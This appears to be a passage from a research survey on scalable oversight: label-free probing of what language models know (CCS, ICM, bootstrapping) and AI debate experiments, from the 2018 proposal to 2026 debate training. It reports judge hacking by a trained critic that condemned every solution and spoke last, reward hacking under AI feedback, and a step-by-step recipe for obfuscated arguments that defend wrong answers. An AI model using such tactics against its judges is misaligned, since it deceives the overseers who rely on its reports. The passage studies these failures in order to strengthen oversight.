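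Schouten and Bloem had traced CCS's taste for salient features to its confidence term. They proposed judging a direction by how well the two halves of each pair cancel relative to how much the scores vary in the first place. In one version, the measure is

variation of (u + v) ÷ (variation of u + variation of v)

where variation means the average squared score after normalisation. If "Yes" and "No" always get exactly opposite scores, the ratio is 0. If the scores are unrelated it is 1, and if they are identical it is 2. A direction with little variation no longer looks consistent merely because all its scores are close to zero, and a direction gains nothing from varying a lot.

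Like VINC-S, this method is an eigenvector problem with a direct solution. Its accuracy matched CCS almost exactly where CCS was reliable and otherwise fell between the best and worst CCS runs. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, 30 runs of CCS scored from 49% to 90%, while the two versions of the direct solution scored 82% and 73%. On RTE, another such dataset, both versions scored 50%. The method made the results repeatable but did not improve accuracy overall.

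The eigenvalues are more useful. Each one measures how consistent its direction is, and on a dataset of product reviews the first eigenvalue clearly stood out. On COPA, where the first direction had tracked pleasantness instead of the correct answer, two stood out, and on SNLI they were spread more evenly. Someone without labels could take such a pattern as a warning that the data contain several candidate features, but it doesn't show which of them is truth. On COPA, Schouten and Bloem had to read examples to identify pleasantness, and they needed the correct answers to show that the second direction tracked truth.

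Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, used CCS to test whether a model contradicts itself. They paired harmful statements with harmless opposites, added "Yes" and "No" to each, and calculated a contradiction index:

p(harmless, Yes) × p(harmful, Yes) + p(harmless, No) × p(harmful, No)

If the probe gives the two "Yes" texts 0.92 and 0.14, and gives each "No" text one minus the matching "Yes" value, the index is about 0.20. If it gives the "Yes" texts 0.85 and 0.88, the index is about 0.77, because the model seems to agree with both statements. In a control, the team replaced "not" with the meaningless "ttt". On the larger models this changed the index by 0.32 on average, while the index differed by 0.07 between negated and reworded pairs, so the index responds to meaning.

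The study covered 16 models with up to 9 billion parameters. In models with at least 2 billion, 28% of layers separated harmful from harmless statements with 75% accuracy or better, compared with 1.6% in smaller models. This is encouraging for scale, although the two groups also differed in architecture and training. Sadiekh and colleagues say they did not aim to improve probing performance. Their metrics are still ambiguous, since a probe that tracked a statement's tone, or the views of a consistent character, could also score well.

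### Internal Coherence Maximization

The most ambitious successor uses no probes. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) had a language model label a dataset, then trained the model further on those labels. They started from base models, which have learned to predict text but have not been trained as assistants. The team, mostly at Anthropic, included Collin Burns, the first author of the CCS paper, and Fabien Roger, who had questioned some readings of that paper.

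Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), looks for the set of labels with the highest score

U = α × P − I

P is mutual predictability. The model estimates the probability of each example's label given all the other examples and their labels, and P is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities. For example, if the statements "honesty is more harmless than lying" and "writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests" are both labeled "True", each label makes the other easier to predict, because one idea of harmlessness explains both.

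The term I counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same maths problem that are both labelled true. Without this penalty, the model can score well by giving every example the same label. This almost always happened on one dataset, but on another the penalty made only a moderate difference. The weight α starts at 50, and the team sometimes lowered it to speed up the search.

There are far too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so ICM searches step by step.

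1. Give eight examples random labels and resolve any contradictions.
2. Pick another example, preferably one logically linked to those already labelled, and give it the label the model finds most likely in light of the others. The search can also return to an earlier example and correct it.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, try the consistent combinations and keep the one with the highest score.
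4. Accept the change if U rises. If U falls by Δ, accept it with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T starts at 10 and shrinks. A drop of 1 has a 90% chance of acceptance at first and a smaller one later, which helps the search escape early mistakes.

The table shows average accuracy after training on the labels. The maths task used the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, and the other tasks used the 70-billion-parameter version. The CCS scores are for the best layer and the better of the two ways to assign "true" and "false", choices that require labels.

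| Task | CCS | ICM | Training on human-made labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is this maths solution correct? | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% (crowd workers' labels) |
| Which blog post did a man write? | – | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct labels) |

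The last task matters because people are bad at it. Five annotators averaged 60%, so ICM brought out a skill in the model that its human supervisors lacked. Scale also seemed to help. On TruthfulQA, ICM did moderately worse than training on correct labels with the 8-billion-parameter model and about as well with the 70-billion-parameter one.

Wen and colleagues also built a chat assistant. ICM labelled 5,000 pairs of replies, a pretrained Claude 4 Sonnet model learned to score replies from those labels, and the team used the scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. On average, the assistant matched one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code. The judge was one of Anthropic's reward models, so the test measured agreement with the company's usual standard. Wen, Ankner and colleagues reported in *Unsupervised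 Elicitation* that the unsupervised assistant outperformed the human-supervised one in an earlier experiment with the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5.

The team also designed a task that ICM could not do. They pretended to prefer poems that mention the sun and asked the model only which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because nothing in the model connects poetic quality with the word "sun". No method could recover such a preference without examples, so this failure is little evidence against ICM in particular. It does show that ICM finds whatever reading of a task is most natural to the model.

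That leaves the critics' objection mostly intact. Wen and colleagues cite it and present mutual predictability as their answer. But the opinions of a sensible character such as Alice would also predict one another and rarely contradict one another. The paper reports no experiment in which the method could find either the truth or a consistent but wrong view.

### A failed replication and cheaper rivals

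In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues reported in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* that they could not reproduce ICM on two of its datasets, even with the official code and settings confirmed by its developers. On Alpaca, the accuracy of the labels rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had finished 256 examples. On the blog posts, it rose to about 65%, then fell to about 60%. Stopping at the peak would not be a fair fix, because finding the peak requires labels. Other researchers told them of similar trouble. Roger worked on this project too, so the criticism did not come only from outsiders.

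They also found that the consistency rule in the TruthfulQA test leaked which answers to a question shared the same correct label. If the model recognised one answer as obviously false, the rule could determine the labels of several others. This may explain part of ICM's best result and part of the apparent benefit of scale, which Wen and colleagues measured on the same dataset.

Much simpler methods came close to ICM anyway. In bootstrapping, the model labels some examples unaided, sees those labels as worked examples in the next round, and labels again. For the maths and Alpaca tasks, it was nearly enough to take the model's unaided labels, remove the contradictions and train on the result. On Alpaca, even a single worked example with a random label brought the model within a percentage point of its accuracy with correct examples. (The original prompts had also ended in a stray space, which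 may have made the untrained model look worse than it was.)

ICM needs far more compute than bootstrapping. It rechecks every existing label whenever it considers a new one, so its compute grows with the square of the dataset's size. Labelling 256 examples with the 70-billion-parameter model took hours on four high-end graphics processors, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

Labels still help. When Shrivastava and colleagues trained on the full datasets, which were more than ten times larger, training on correct labels gained about ten percentage points. The simple methods mostly gained nothing, and some collapsed to near chance. The team did not test ICM at that size, so it may match correct labels only on small training sets.

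In one side experiment, they trained a probe on a version of ICM's mutual predictability, and it did about as well as CCS. In hindsight this didn't surprise them, since both objectives reward scores far from the boundary between true and false. If that explanation is right, mutual predictability may favour salient features for the same reason CCS's confidence term does.

In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) offer a theory of why such methods work. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of its joint probability, which is the probability of the first answer, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. If a model assigns the first answer a probability of 0.6, and the second a probability of 0.9 given the first, the joint probability is 0.54. Bootstrapping approximately maximises coherence, and ICM maximises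 a close variant. Choosing coherent answers favours simple explanations, where the pretrained model determines what counts as simple.

The main theorem shows that, among methods of this kind that also use some labels, the best worst-case guarantee comes from using the model whose probabilities are closest to the process that generates the correct answers. In other words, the supervision comes from the pretraining text, so there is reason to expect good results on school maths and reason for doubt wherever that text contains a popular and coherent mistake.

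### Tests with the comfortable conditions removed

Canavan and colleagues argued that the usual test datasets have three convenient properties that real ones would often lack. In the usual datasets, truth is the most salient feature, the training data contain equal numbers of true and false examples, and every question has an answer the model could know. The researchers built datasets without each property and tested CCS, PCA, bootstrapping and several other methods on them. They also tested probes trained on an easy labelled task, comparing the sizes of numbers, in the hope that the probes would transfer to a hard one.

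**Salient features.** Most methods lost more than ten percentage points on the maths problems with a professor's answer. Most lost less than five points when one of the solutions had odd punctuation, and less than two when the tense changed. On fact-checked political statements, nearly every method followed political leaning even when the prompt asked about facts, just as CCS did. When the prompt asked about sexual explicitness in news site comments, nearly all of them tracked toxicity at least as closely.

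Results with unbalanced training data were mixed. When the training set contained only wrong maths solutions, CCS and PCA did at least as well as with balanced data, which surprised the team. With only correct solutions, they did much worse. A more realistic task was to detect malicious sequences of computer commands after training on data that were 99% or 100% safe. No method trained on those data reached an AUC above 0.75. The probe trained on number comparisons instead of those data reached 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.67 with the 8B model.

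The team mixed maths solutions with political value judgements, which have no correct answer, so a good method should be unsure about them. They measured how much of the variation in a method's scores came from the maths. A figure of 50% means that the method was equally confident about both kinds of question, and no method without correct labels for the task reached 60%. Their blog post, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), adds that bootstrapping ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct. The team concedes that mixing maths with politics is artificial.

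They then tried two remedies. The first combined 128 or 256 probes, on the theory that at least some of them track truth. The second added labels from the easy task, either in the CCS loss or to weight the probes. Combined PCA probes were the only method that tracked facts more than political leaning, but they failed on the news comments, where only bootstrapping avoided the toxicity feature. No technique was reliable across all three challenges.

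The team used labels to decide which end of each unsupervised probe meant "true", so these results, if anything, overstate how well the probes work. Canavan and colleagues also point out that such failures would go unnoticed in real use. If someone relies on a label-free method to catch an AI breaking the law in ways people can't detect, they have no correct answers to check it against.

### The critics' prediction so far

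Farquhar and colleagues have been mostly right so far. No label-free method has yet reliably found the correct answers when the prompt contains a character's opinion. Cluster normalisation came closest. It raised CCS from 0.56 to 0.77 when the prompt contained Alice's opinion, but the gain did not carry over to the professor. The critics were probably too pessimistic about how easily an implied opinion misleads a probe.

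ICM was partly successful as a more accurate successor to CCS. It beat CCS by 10 to 28 percentage points on three tasks, but nobody outside its own team has reliably reproduced it, and methods that need less compute do nearly as well. It is still unclear whether ICM resists a salient falsehood. Canavan and colleagues did not run it on their datasets, using bootstrapping, a related method that needs less compute, instead. They also left out every method that trains the language model further.

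Whether scale would help is also unclear, because Canavan and colleagues ran all their tests with salient features on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Larger models did better in some of the other experiments, such as the one with malicious commands, but the probe in that experiment was trained on labels. A larger model might represent the truth more prominently, but it might equally represent other people's opinions more prominently, as the critics expect.

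Someone could settle much of this quickly, since the datasets are public and bootstrapping takes minutes to hours on a 70-billion-parameter model. In the discussion under the January post, one of the researchers said they would change their mind about using such a technique if it solved 90% of the problem across reasonable stress tests, including new ones built by other people, without exploiting the gap between benchmarks and real use.

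## Why did early tests of AI debate disappoint, and what were stronger debaters expected to change?

Contrast-consistent search and its successors try to extract what a model knows without relying on people's judgement, whereas debate tries to make that judgement good enough to supervise AI systems. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems to argue against each other in front of a person, who could then supervise them on questions too hard to judge unaided.

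### The 2018 proposal

The simplest version is a game between two AI systems, which can be copies of one model.

1. Both see a question, and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a set limit.
3. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the side that gave the most true and useful information.
4. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense, so both systems learn to win more often.

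After training, users can ask for an answer without running a debate. The system should answer honestly, because in training an opponent would have exposed a dishonest answer. This works only if "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", as Irving and colleagues put it. They treated this as an empirical claim, to be tested separately for each kind of question.

A debate can settle a question without anyone going through all the relevant arguments. Suppose Alice gives the wrong count of the prime numbers below 2²⁰ (about a million). She also has to say how many lie in the lower half of the range, which fixes her count for the upper half. At least one of these two counts must be wrong, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half the same way, and after 20 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to add and subtract, then check whether that number is prime.

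Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect debaters, a judge who can only make quick checks could settle any problem in PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it takes an astronomically long time. But the proof assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power. Bob has to know the true count for each half, and no real system could work that out for very large numbers.

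Their only experiment used images of handwritten digits. A classifier that saw six pixels identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time, and 88.9% of the time when two competing agents chose the pixels. Another paper from that year, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), called the experiment promising but cautioned that lying might be no harder than refuting a lie when statements are difficult to check, and that people might misjudge debaters who are better than they are at persuasion and deception.

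### Debates that did not help the judge

Language models were too weak to debate in 2018, so several early tests used human debaters. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) used QuALITY, a dataset of questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words. Experienced writers read the stories and argued briefly for either the right answer or a tempting wrong one, with up to three quotations as evidence, and earned a bonus whenever a judge picked their side. The judges, 194 crowd workers, had 90 seconds with each story.

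Quotations helped the judges, but adding arguments did not. On about half of the questions, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with quotations added, and 71.7% with quotations and arguments. On the other questions, they also did best with quotations and no arguments. Nearly a quarter of the workers who answered a follow-up survey said they had stopped trusting the arguments or never used them.

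Parrish and colleagues suggested that debate might need more turns, because their writers had never responded to each other. They tested this within months, in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). Ten professional writers added rebuttals to the existing arguments, and judges had up to five minutes for each decision. Judges chose the right answer 74.8% of the time without arguments and 72.2% of the time with arguments and rebuttals. The second turn therefore did not make debate helpful to judges, and the small drop in accuracy could easily be chance.

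Michael and colleagues kept the QuALITY questions but hid the story from the judges, who saw only the arguments and the passages debaters quoted. Judges could also question the debaters and continue for as long as they liked, though continuing slightly lowered their score. Most of the debaters belonged to New York University's debate team.

The comparison condition was consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer while the judge asks questions. The experimenters pick the consultant's side at random, so the consultant is wrong half the time and a judge who always agrees scores 50%. Consultancy represents the worst case of training on human ratings, in which the model merely sounds right.

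With human debaters, judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. With GPT-4, they were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much of the story as people did, and about a third of what it quoted in debates was repetition. It was also worse at misleading judges. When arguing for the wrong answer, GPT-4 consultants misled judges 13% of the time, compared with 40% for human consultants. Judges did worse when the GPT-4 consultant argued for the right answer, and were wrong 26% of the time.

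### The promise in a testable form

Michael and colleagues expected stronger AI systems to widen the accuracy gap between debate and consultancy, because moving from weak AI debaters to skilled human ones seemed to make debate more accurate and consultancy less accurate. Their error analysis supported this prediction. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, a mistake that more skilled debaters should make less often. In 52% of the wrong consultancy verdicts, the judge could not get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, which should become harder as consultants improve.

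This promise is much better than "a stronger model may work" because it predicts two trends in opposite directions. It would fail if judges' accuracy in debates did not rise with the debaters' skill.

The evidence for this was weak, however. The percentages correspond to 11 of 24 debates and 13 of 25 consultancies, and one error could have several causes. In nine of the 24 debates, the judge overlooked a clear argument that the honest debater had made, so a better debater might not have helped. The human and GPT-4 results did not differ statistically significantly under either protocol. Michael and colleagues acknowledged that dishonest debaters would become more skilled too, and that their human debaters might have missed effective dishonest strategies.

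Bowman, a co-author of this study and both of Parrish's, made a vaguer promise about a harder test, GPQA. It consists of science questions that people trained in a different field struggle to answer even with a search engine. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a set of slides from the same period, Bowman wrote that full demonstrations with AI debaters on GPQA "will need to wait for better LLMs".

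### More persuasive debaters and a hidden story

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested both predicted trends on QuALITY, again with the story hidden. They made debaters more persuasive without retraining them, mainly by best-of-N selection. A model writes, say, 16 versions of an argument, and a second model that has not read the story picks the one most likely to win over a judge. A tool marked which quotations really came from the story. These were the results with GPT-4-Turbo and 16 versions:

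| Help for the judge | Human judges | Language-model judges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

The team also ran a tournament among 20 debaters, made from four language models with different amounts of selection, and rated their persuasiveness with the Elo system used in chess. The more persuasive a debater was, the greater its advantage when it argued for the right answer. As predicted, judges were more accurate when the debater facing a copy of itself had a higher rating, and less accurate when consultants were more persuasive.

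The consultancy trend is the less convincing of the two. In a later talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael pointed out that the AI judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time. A judge that credulous will always score close to 50%, so its low accuracy is weak evidence about how consultancy would work with a sensible judge. The human judges did much better, although they too were more accurate with debate.

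Khan and colleagues attributed most of the remaining errors to the debaters. When human judges got a debate wrong, the most common cause was a weak argument for the right answer, usually with badly chosen quotations. So the study found that stronger debaters helped on QuALITY, and it also suggested that even better debaters would help more.

The more serious objection is that debaters had read the story and judges had not, but they were otherwise about equally capable, at least when both were language models. A judge with no help is close to guessing, so almost any reliable information will improve the result. In a side experiment, Khan and colleagues found that language-model judges did best when they saw only quotations and no arguments, much like Parrish's crowd workers. Without the quotation tool, a dishonest debater could invent a different story. Khan and colleagues acknowledged both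 limits and expected that useful forms of debate would need checkable evidence. But a future AI may know things it can't quote, or reason in ways its supervisors can't follow.

The tests were also limited because judges had no prior opinions about these fictional stories. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested people who held mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy on factual claims from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%. This is encouraging, since strong opinions could easily have made debate useless.

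### When the judge can see everything

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, argued that hiding the text from the judge was an artificial way to make it weak. They ran nine tasks, including mathematics, logic, general knowledge and GPQA, and hid the text in only three. In the other six, the judge saw everything the debaters saw but was usually a less capable model. The debaters were copies of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro.

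Debate beat consultancy on every task, but Kenton and colleagues considered consultancy a weak baseline because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. Debate had trouble beating the simplest alternative, which was to let the judge answer alone.

On the hidden-text tasks, debate helped every judge except the weakest, a small model called Gemma 7B. But all the judges did better still when they could read the text themselves, including Gemma. On the five text-only tasks with nothing hidden, the results depended on the judge:

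- GPT-3.5 did better with a debate than alone (p = 0.037).
- Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no statistically significant difference (p = 0.1).
- Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse with a debate than alone.

Kenton and colleagues gave most weight to the two judges of intermediate strength, because Gemma was probably too weak to follow the arguments, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself, so their arguments gave it little new information. On the remaining task, which combined text and images, debate made no significant difference.

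More skilled debaters did little to change this. On the hidden-text tasks, judges were more accurate when the debaters had higher Elo ratings, but the effect was smaller than in Khan's study. On the other tasks, judges' accuracy had little relation to Elo. Choosing the best of four arguments made debaters more persuasive without making judges significantly more accurate, which the team called a mildly negative sign for training. Extra rounds of debate did not help either.

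Debate did show an advantage when Kenton and colleagues looked separately at cases where the model argued for the answer it would have chosen itself, which is closer to how developers would use such a system. Judges mostly agreed with a single consultant, whether it was right or wrong. When the model faced an opponent, judges caught far more of the wrong answers, though they also sometimes rejected right ones. This matters a lot for training, because a judge who accepts a model's confident mistakes rewards the model for making them.

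Stronger debaters therefore brought only part of the expected improvement. GPT-4's failure on QuALITY disappeared once researchers used a newer version and selected its arguments, and a separate team at Google found the same gain over consultancy. But when the judge could see everything, debate still hardly beat the judge working alone. These results come from 2023 and 2024 models, which are now far behind the best. They show that debate fell short of expectations at that level of skill, but not whether it still would with more capable models.

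Supporters next proposed training the judges and the debaters. Kenton and colleagues suspected that ordinary training had prepared their judges to answer questions, not to weigh arguments. Michael called the Google results "a little bit disappointing" and expected debate to need as much investment as developers had put into training on human ratings. That may well be right, but it also makes the promise expensive for anyone outside a large company to test. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) took up the proposal to train debaters.

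### Obfuscated arguments

Some failures may persist even with more skilled debaters. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported experiments in which people debated tricky physics questions. They had already changed the rules to stop debaters from dodging questions or exploiting ambiguous words, but one problem remained, which they called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater could build an argument that both sides knew was wrong, though neither could find the mistake.

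Their recipe doesn't require the dishonest debater to know where the flaw is either:

1. Start from the answer you have to defend.
2. Choose a related subclaim that is probably true if your answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if your answer is wrong.
3. Make sure that the subclaim would support your answer and sounds like something an honest debater would say.
4. Argue that it is true and implies your answer, then repeat.

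After enough repetitions, a debater defending a wrong answer has probably made several false subclaims substantial enough to support it. The opponent can only reply that there must be a mistake somewhere.

A simple example uses RSA-2048, a very large number whose prime factors nobody knew. The honest debater proves that the number has factors with a test that doesn't find them. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but saying which would reveal something about the factors, and repeating the game would reveal the factors themselves. The dishonest debater can also say that the honest proof has a mistake somewhere too. Barnes and Christiano thought that judges could learn to distrust this trick. They were more worried about their physics questions, because they could build obfuscated arguments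 for every question they had studied and saw no clear way to tell them from honest ones.

Greater skill would help the honest debater find flaws in today's arguments, but an equally skilled opponent could write arguments whose flaws are harder to find. The 2018 theorem avoids this problem only because it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano wrote that they had no fix. Michael and colleagues did not find obfuscation to be a significant problem in their debates, but those debates were about short stories, where a debater could settle a point by quoting a sentence, so the result is weak evidence about long chains of reasoning.

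### Prover-estimator debate

One reply, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), gives an honest debater a way to win without unlimited computing power. But debaters have to write out the complete argument in a form people can check. For a large computer program, they would have to document how and why every piece works.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, tried to keep the short debates of the original protocol. In their version, Alice, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, estimates how likely the subclaims are to be true and no longer has to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and bets on whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that subclaim.

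Suppose Alice defends a false claim by splitting it into four subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Under the old rules, Bob would have to guess, with a one-in-four chance of being right. If Alice repeated the trick at every level, his chance of guessing right five rounds in a row would be about one in a thousand. Under the new rules, Bob can say that exactly one of the four is false and that each has a 75% chance of being true. If Alice bets that 75% is too low, she wins 0.25 if the subclaim is true and loses 0.75 if it is false, so on average she gets 0.75 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.75 = 0. Betting that 75% is too high also averages zero, so she gains nothing from the obfuscation.

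The main theorem generalises this example. Whatever strategy Alice uses, Bob can keep her from gaining much from a wrong answer, using computing power comparable to hers. Under two assumptions, the theorem also covers an honest Alice facing a Bob who gives absurdly low estimates. The stakes rise each round, and Bob must eventually either give an accurate estimate or face the human judge, at which point Alice wins back more than she has lost.

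The provability condition requires Alice to know the right answer to every subclaim in her own argument. The guarantee does not cover her if she is right for reasons she can't break down into subclaims she can also answer.

The argument must be stable, meaning that small chances of error in the subclaims don't add up to a large chance of error in the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion may be wrong with probability at most ρε, so a smaller ρ means a more stable argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies support. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are. An argument that needs all of its q subclaims to be true has a ρ of q.

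Without stability, the protocol rejects even a correct argument, because it can't distinguish a fragile true argument from an obfuscated false one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety. But Barnes and Christiano noted that honest arguments in their physics debates were also long, and that one error in any of many places could undermine them. The new protocol would probably reject many of those too.

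The theorem's usefulness depends heavily on stability. As a rough example, suppose a debate splits a proof in half 20 times, and the proof has about a million steps that must all be right. Then ρ is 2, and the theorem guarantees an honest Alice a reward of only 1/2²¹, or about one in two million. Keeping a dishonest Alice's profit below that requires a bound on Bob's computing that grows with the square of two million, which is over four trillion. Checking all million steps would take less work. Splitting claims into more subclaims can allow more stable arguments, but each additional subclaim multiplies the bound on Bob's computing by at least eight.

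The proof also assumes that the human judge answers the final questions correctly, so its guarantee does not cover a judge with a systematic bias. An earlier version of the main theorem had an error in its definition of stability, and members of the team found and corrected it by the July 2026 revision.

Whether debate can overcome obfuscation is still an open question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have a theorem for arguments that meet their conditions, but it doesn't show how many important questions have such arguments. The theorem does give developers a way to detect failed training without knowing the correct answers. If Alice can't find stable arguments that she can also answer, her average reward in training should fall below a threshold that developers can calculate beforehand.

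## Did training the debaters deliver what was promised?

The debates described so far used language models that had not been trained to win them. But debate began as a training method, and after the mixed early results its supporters expected training to bring out an advantage that untrained debaters had mostly failed to show. Five teams have now tested that expectation, four by training debaters and one by imitating training with a method that takes less compute.

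The first two teams measured whether a judge picked the correct one of two answers, while the 2026 experiments measured whether the model's own answers became more accurate. The second measure is closer to what developers want, because they would release the trained model without an opponent or a judge.

### Debates about hidden stories

In 2023, Ansh Radhakrishnan at Anthropic trained models based on Claude 2 to argue about QuALITY stories that the judge could not read. Each debater wrote one argument without seeing its opponent's, because earlier models had failed to engage with each other's arguments. The reward was the margin by which the judge preferred the debater's answer.

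Radhakrishnan also trained the judge on the correct answers. Its accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, while a judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67%. The debaters also learned to win more often. But for any given judge, accuracy was not strongly related to the debaters' skill, although supporters had predicted that it would be. The gain may therefore have come entirely from training the judge. Radhakrishnan thought current models were probably not capable enough to show the predicted trend, but did not say how capable a model would need to be.

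Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, found the trend with much smaller debaters, based on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. They first tuned a GPT-4 Turbo judge on verdicts from human judges, because the untuned version agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time. They then kept the judge fixed while training the debaters. At each turn, a debater wrote two speeches, the debate continued from both, and training favoured the speech that left the judge more confident in the debater's side.

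Judges were 4 percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with the same debaters before this training. Training consultants to persuade the judge brought no such gain. The team also compared several ways of presenting the arguments on 433 questions, averaging over different stages of training.

| What the judge read | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| One consultant | 68% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
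| A consultant for each answer, side by side | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Most of debate's advantage over a single consultant came from the judge seeing a case for each answer. Letting the debaters respond to each other added at most two points, and the judge did just as well with one-round debates, where neither debater could respond. Yet the original argument for debate was that an opponent would refute lies.

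Training also improved the debaters' arguments. After training, debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story, while consultants repeated themselves more. The debaters that did best with the tuned judge also did best with an untuned GPT-4o, but this was much less true of consultants, which had apparently learned what worked on one particular judge. Arnesen and colleagues had good evidence that debate discourages this, but only for questions that a debater can settle by quoting a text.

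### A critic that attacks everything

In later experiments, the two sides had different jobs. A proposer wrote its own solution to a problem, a critic attacked it, and the judge decided whether the solution was correct. In a 2026 project, a team trained Alibaba's Qwen3-30B in both roles on competition maths, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as the judge.

The proposer's accuracy on new problems rose, ending above that of a model trained without a critic and below that of a model rewarded for correct answers, as the team had hoped. But the judge became worse. After about 50 training steps, it increasingly rejected correct solutions because the critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh language. When given two turns, the critic first agreed with the solution and then denounced it in its last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

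This is judge hacking, which means winning the judge's approval by exploiting its weaknesses rather than by being right. The rules encouraged it because the critic was rewarded only when the judge rejected the solution, was not penalized for false accusations, and spoke last. The proposer still improved because a good solution remained its best chance of winning approval, even when the judge would probably reject it.

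These results came from one random starting point per method, and the team put more work into the instructions for debate than into those for the baseline. When Qwen3-30B itself was the judge, the methods barely differed because that judge was almost perfect from the start.

### An imitation of training

Training debaters is expensive, so the research group Arcadia Alignment looked for a cheaper way to compare debate rules. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker open model scored every pair. The team calculated what would happen if each side picked its best option from a larger or smaller sample.

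Suppose the judge gives solution A scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 after three different critiques, and solution B scores of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6. A does better against a critic that picks at random, averaging 0.67 to B's 0.63, but B does better against a critic that always picks the most damaging critique, scoring 0.6 to A's 0.3. A proposer that expects a strong critic should therefore choose B, which has no serious weakness.

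The team tried this on 28 questions about programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs. Without a critic, choosing the solutions the judge liked best made the programming answers less accurate, another case of judge hacking. Adding a critic removed this effect, but it made almost no difference whether the critic picked its most damaging critique out of ten or used the first one it wrote. A round of rebuttals helped on programming and puzzles but hurt on proofs.

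If this result holds for real training, an ordinary critic with good instructions is enough, and a contest between two improving debaters adds little. The team did not claim to have settled this. Its estimates were too noisy to detect small gains, and the questions may have been too easy for a better critic to matter. Choosing among existing answers also can't teach a model a trick that works on every question, but months of training against one judge might.

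### Google's 2026 training runs

The largest test comes from Google DeepMind. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition maths, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), an AI judge supplies the reward. Kenton also led Google's 2024 tests, in which debate hardly helped judges who could see everything the debaters could. The judge in the new test could see everything too, but this time the debaters were trained to debate.

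The judge never changed during training. It could solve about 66% of the problems itself, and the model started slightly below that level but soon surpassed it. This gap simulates a future in which developers use one generation of AI to supervise the next.

Each debate went as follows.

1. The model, in the role of Alice, reasons privately and then writes a solution.
2. The same model, in the role of Bob, reads the solution, reasons privately and writes a short critique.
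3. The judge reads both and decides whether Alice's final answer is correct. It does this eight times, and Alice's reward is the share of verdicts in her favour. If six of the eight favour her, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25.
4. Training adjusts the model in both roles.

The baseline left out Bob, so the judge saw only Alice's solution. A third version replaced the judge with the correct answers to show how well the model could do with perfect supervision.

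| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
| --- | --- |
| Judge reading the solution alone | 72.6% |
| Judge reading the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and the run with the correct answers (2.1 of 4.7 points). The statistics overstate how certain this gain is, because they treat several attempts at the same problem as independent. The estimate also rests on three baseline runs, four debate runs and a single run with the correct answers.

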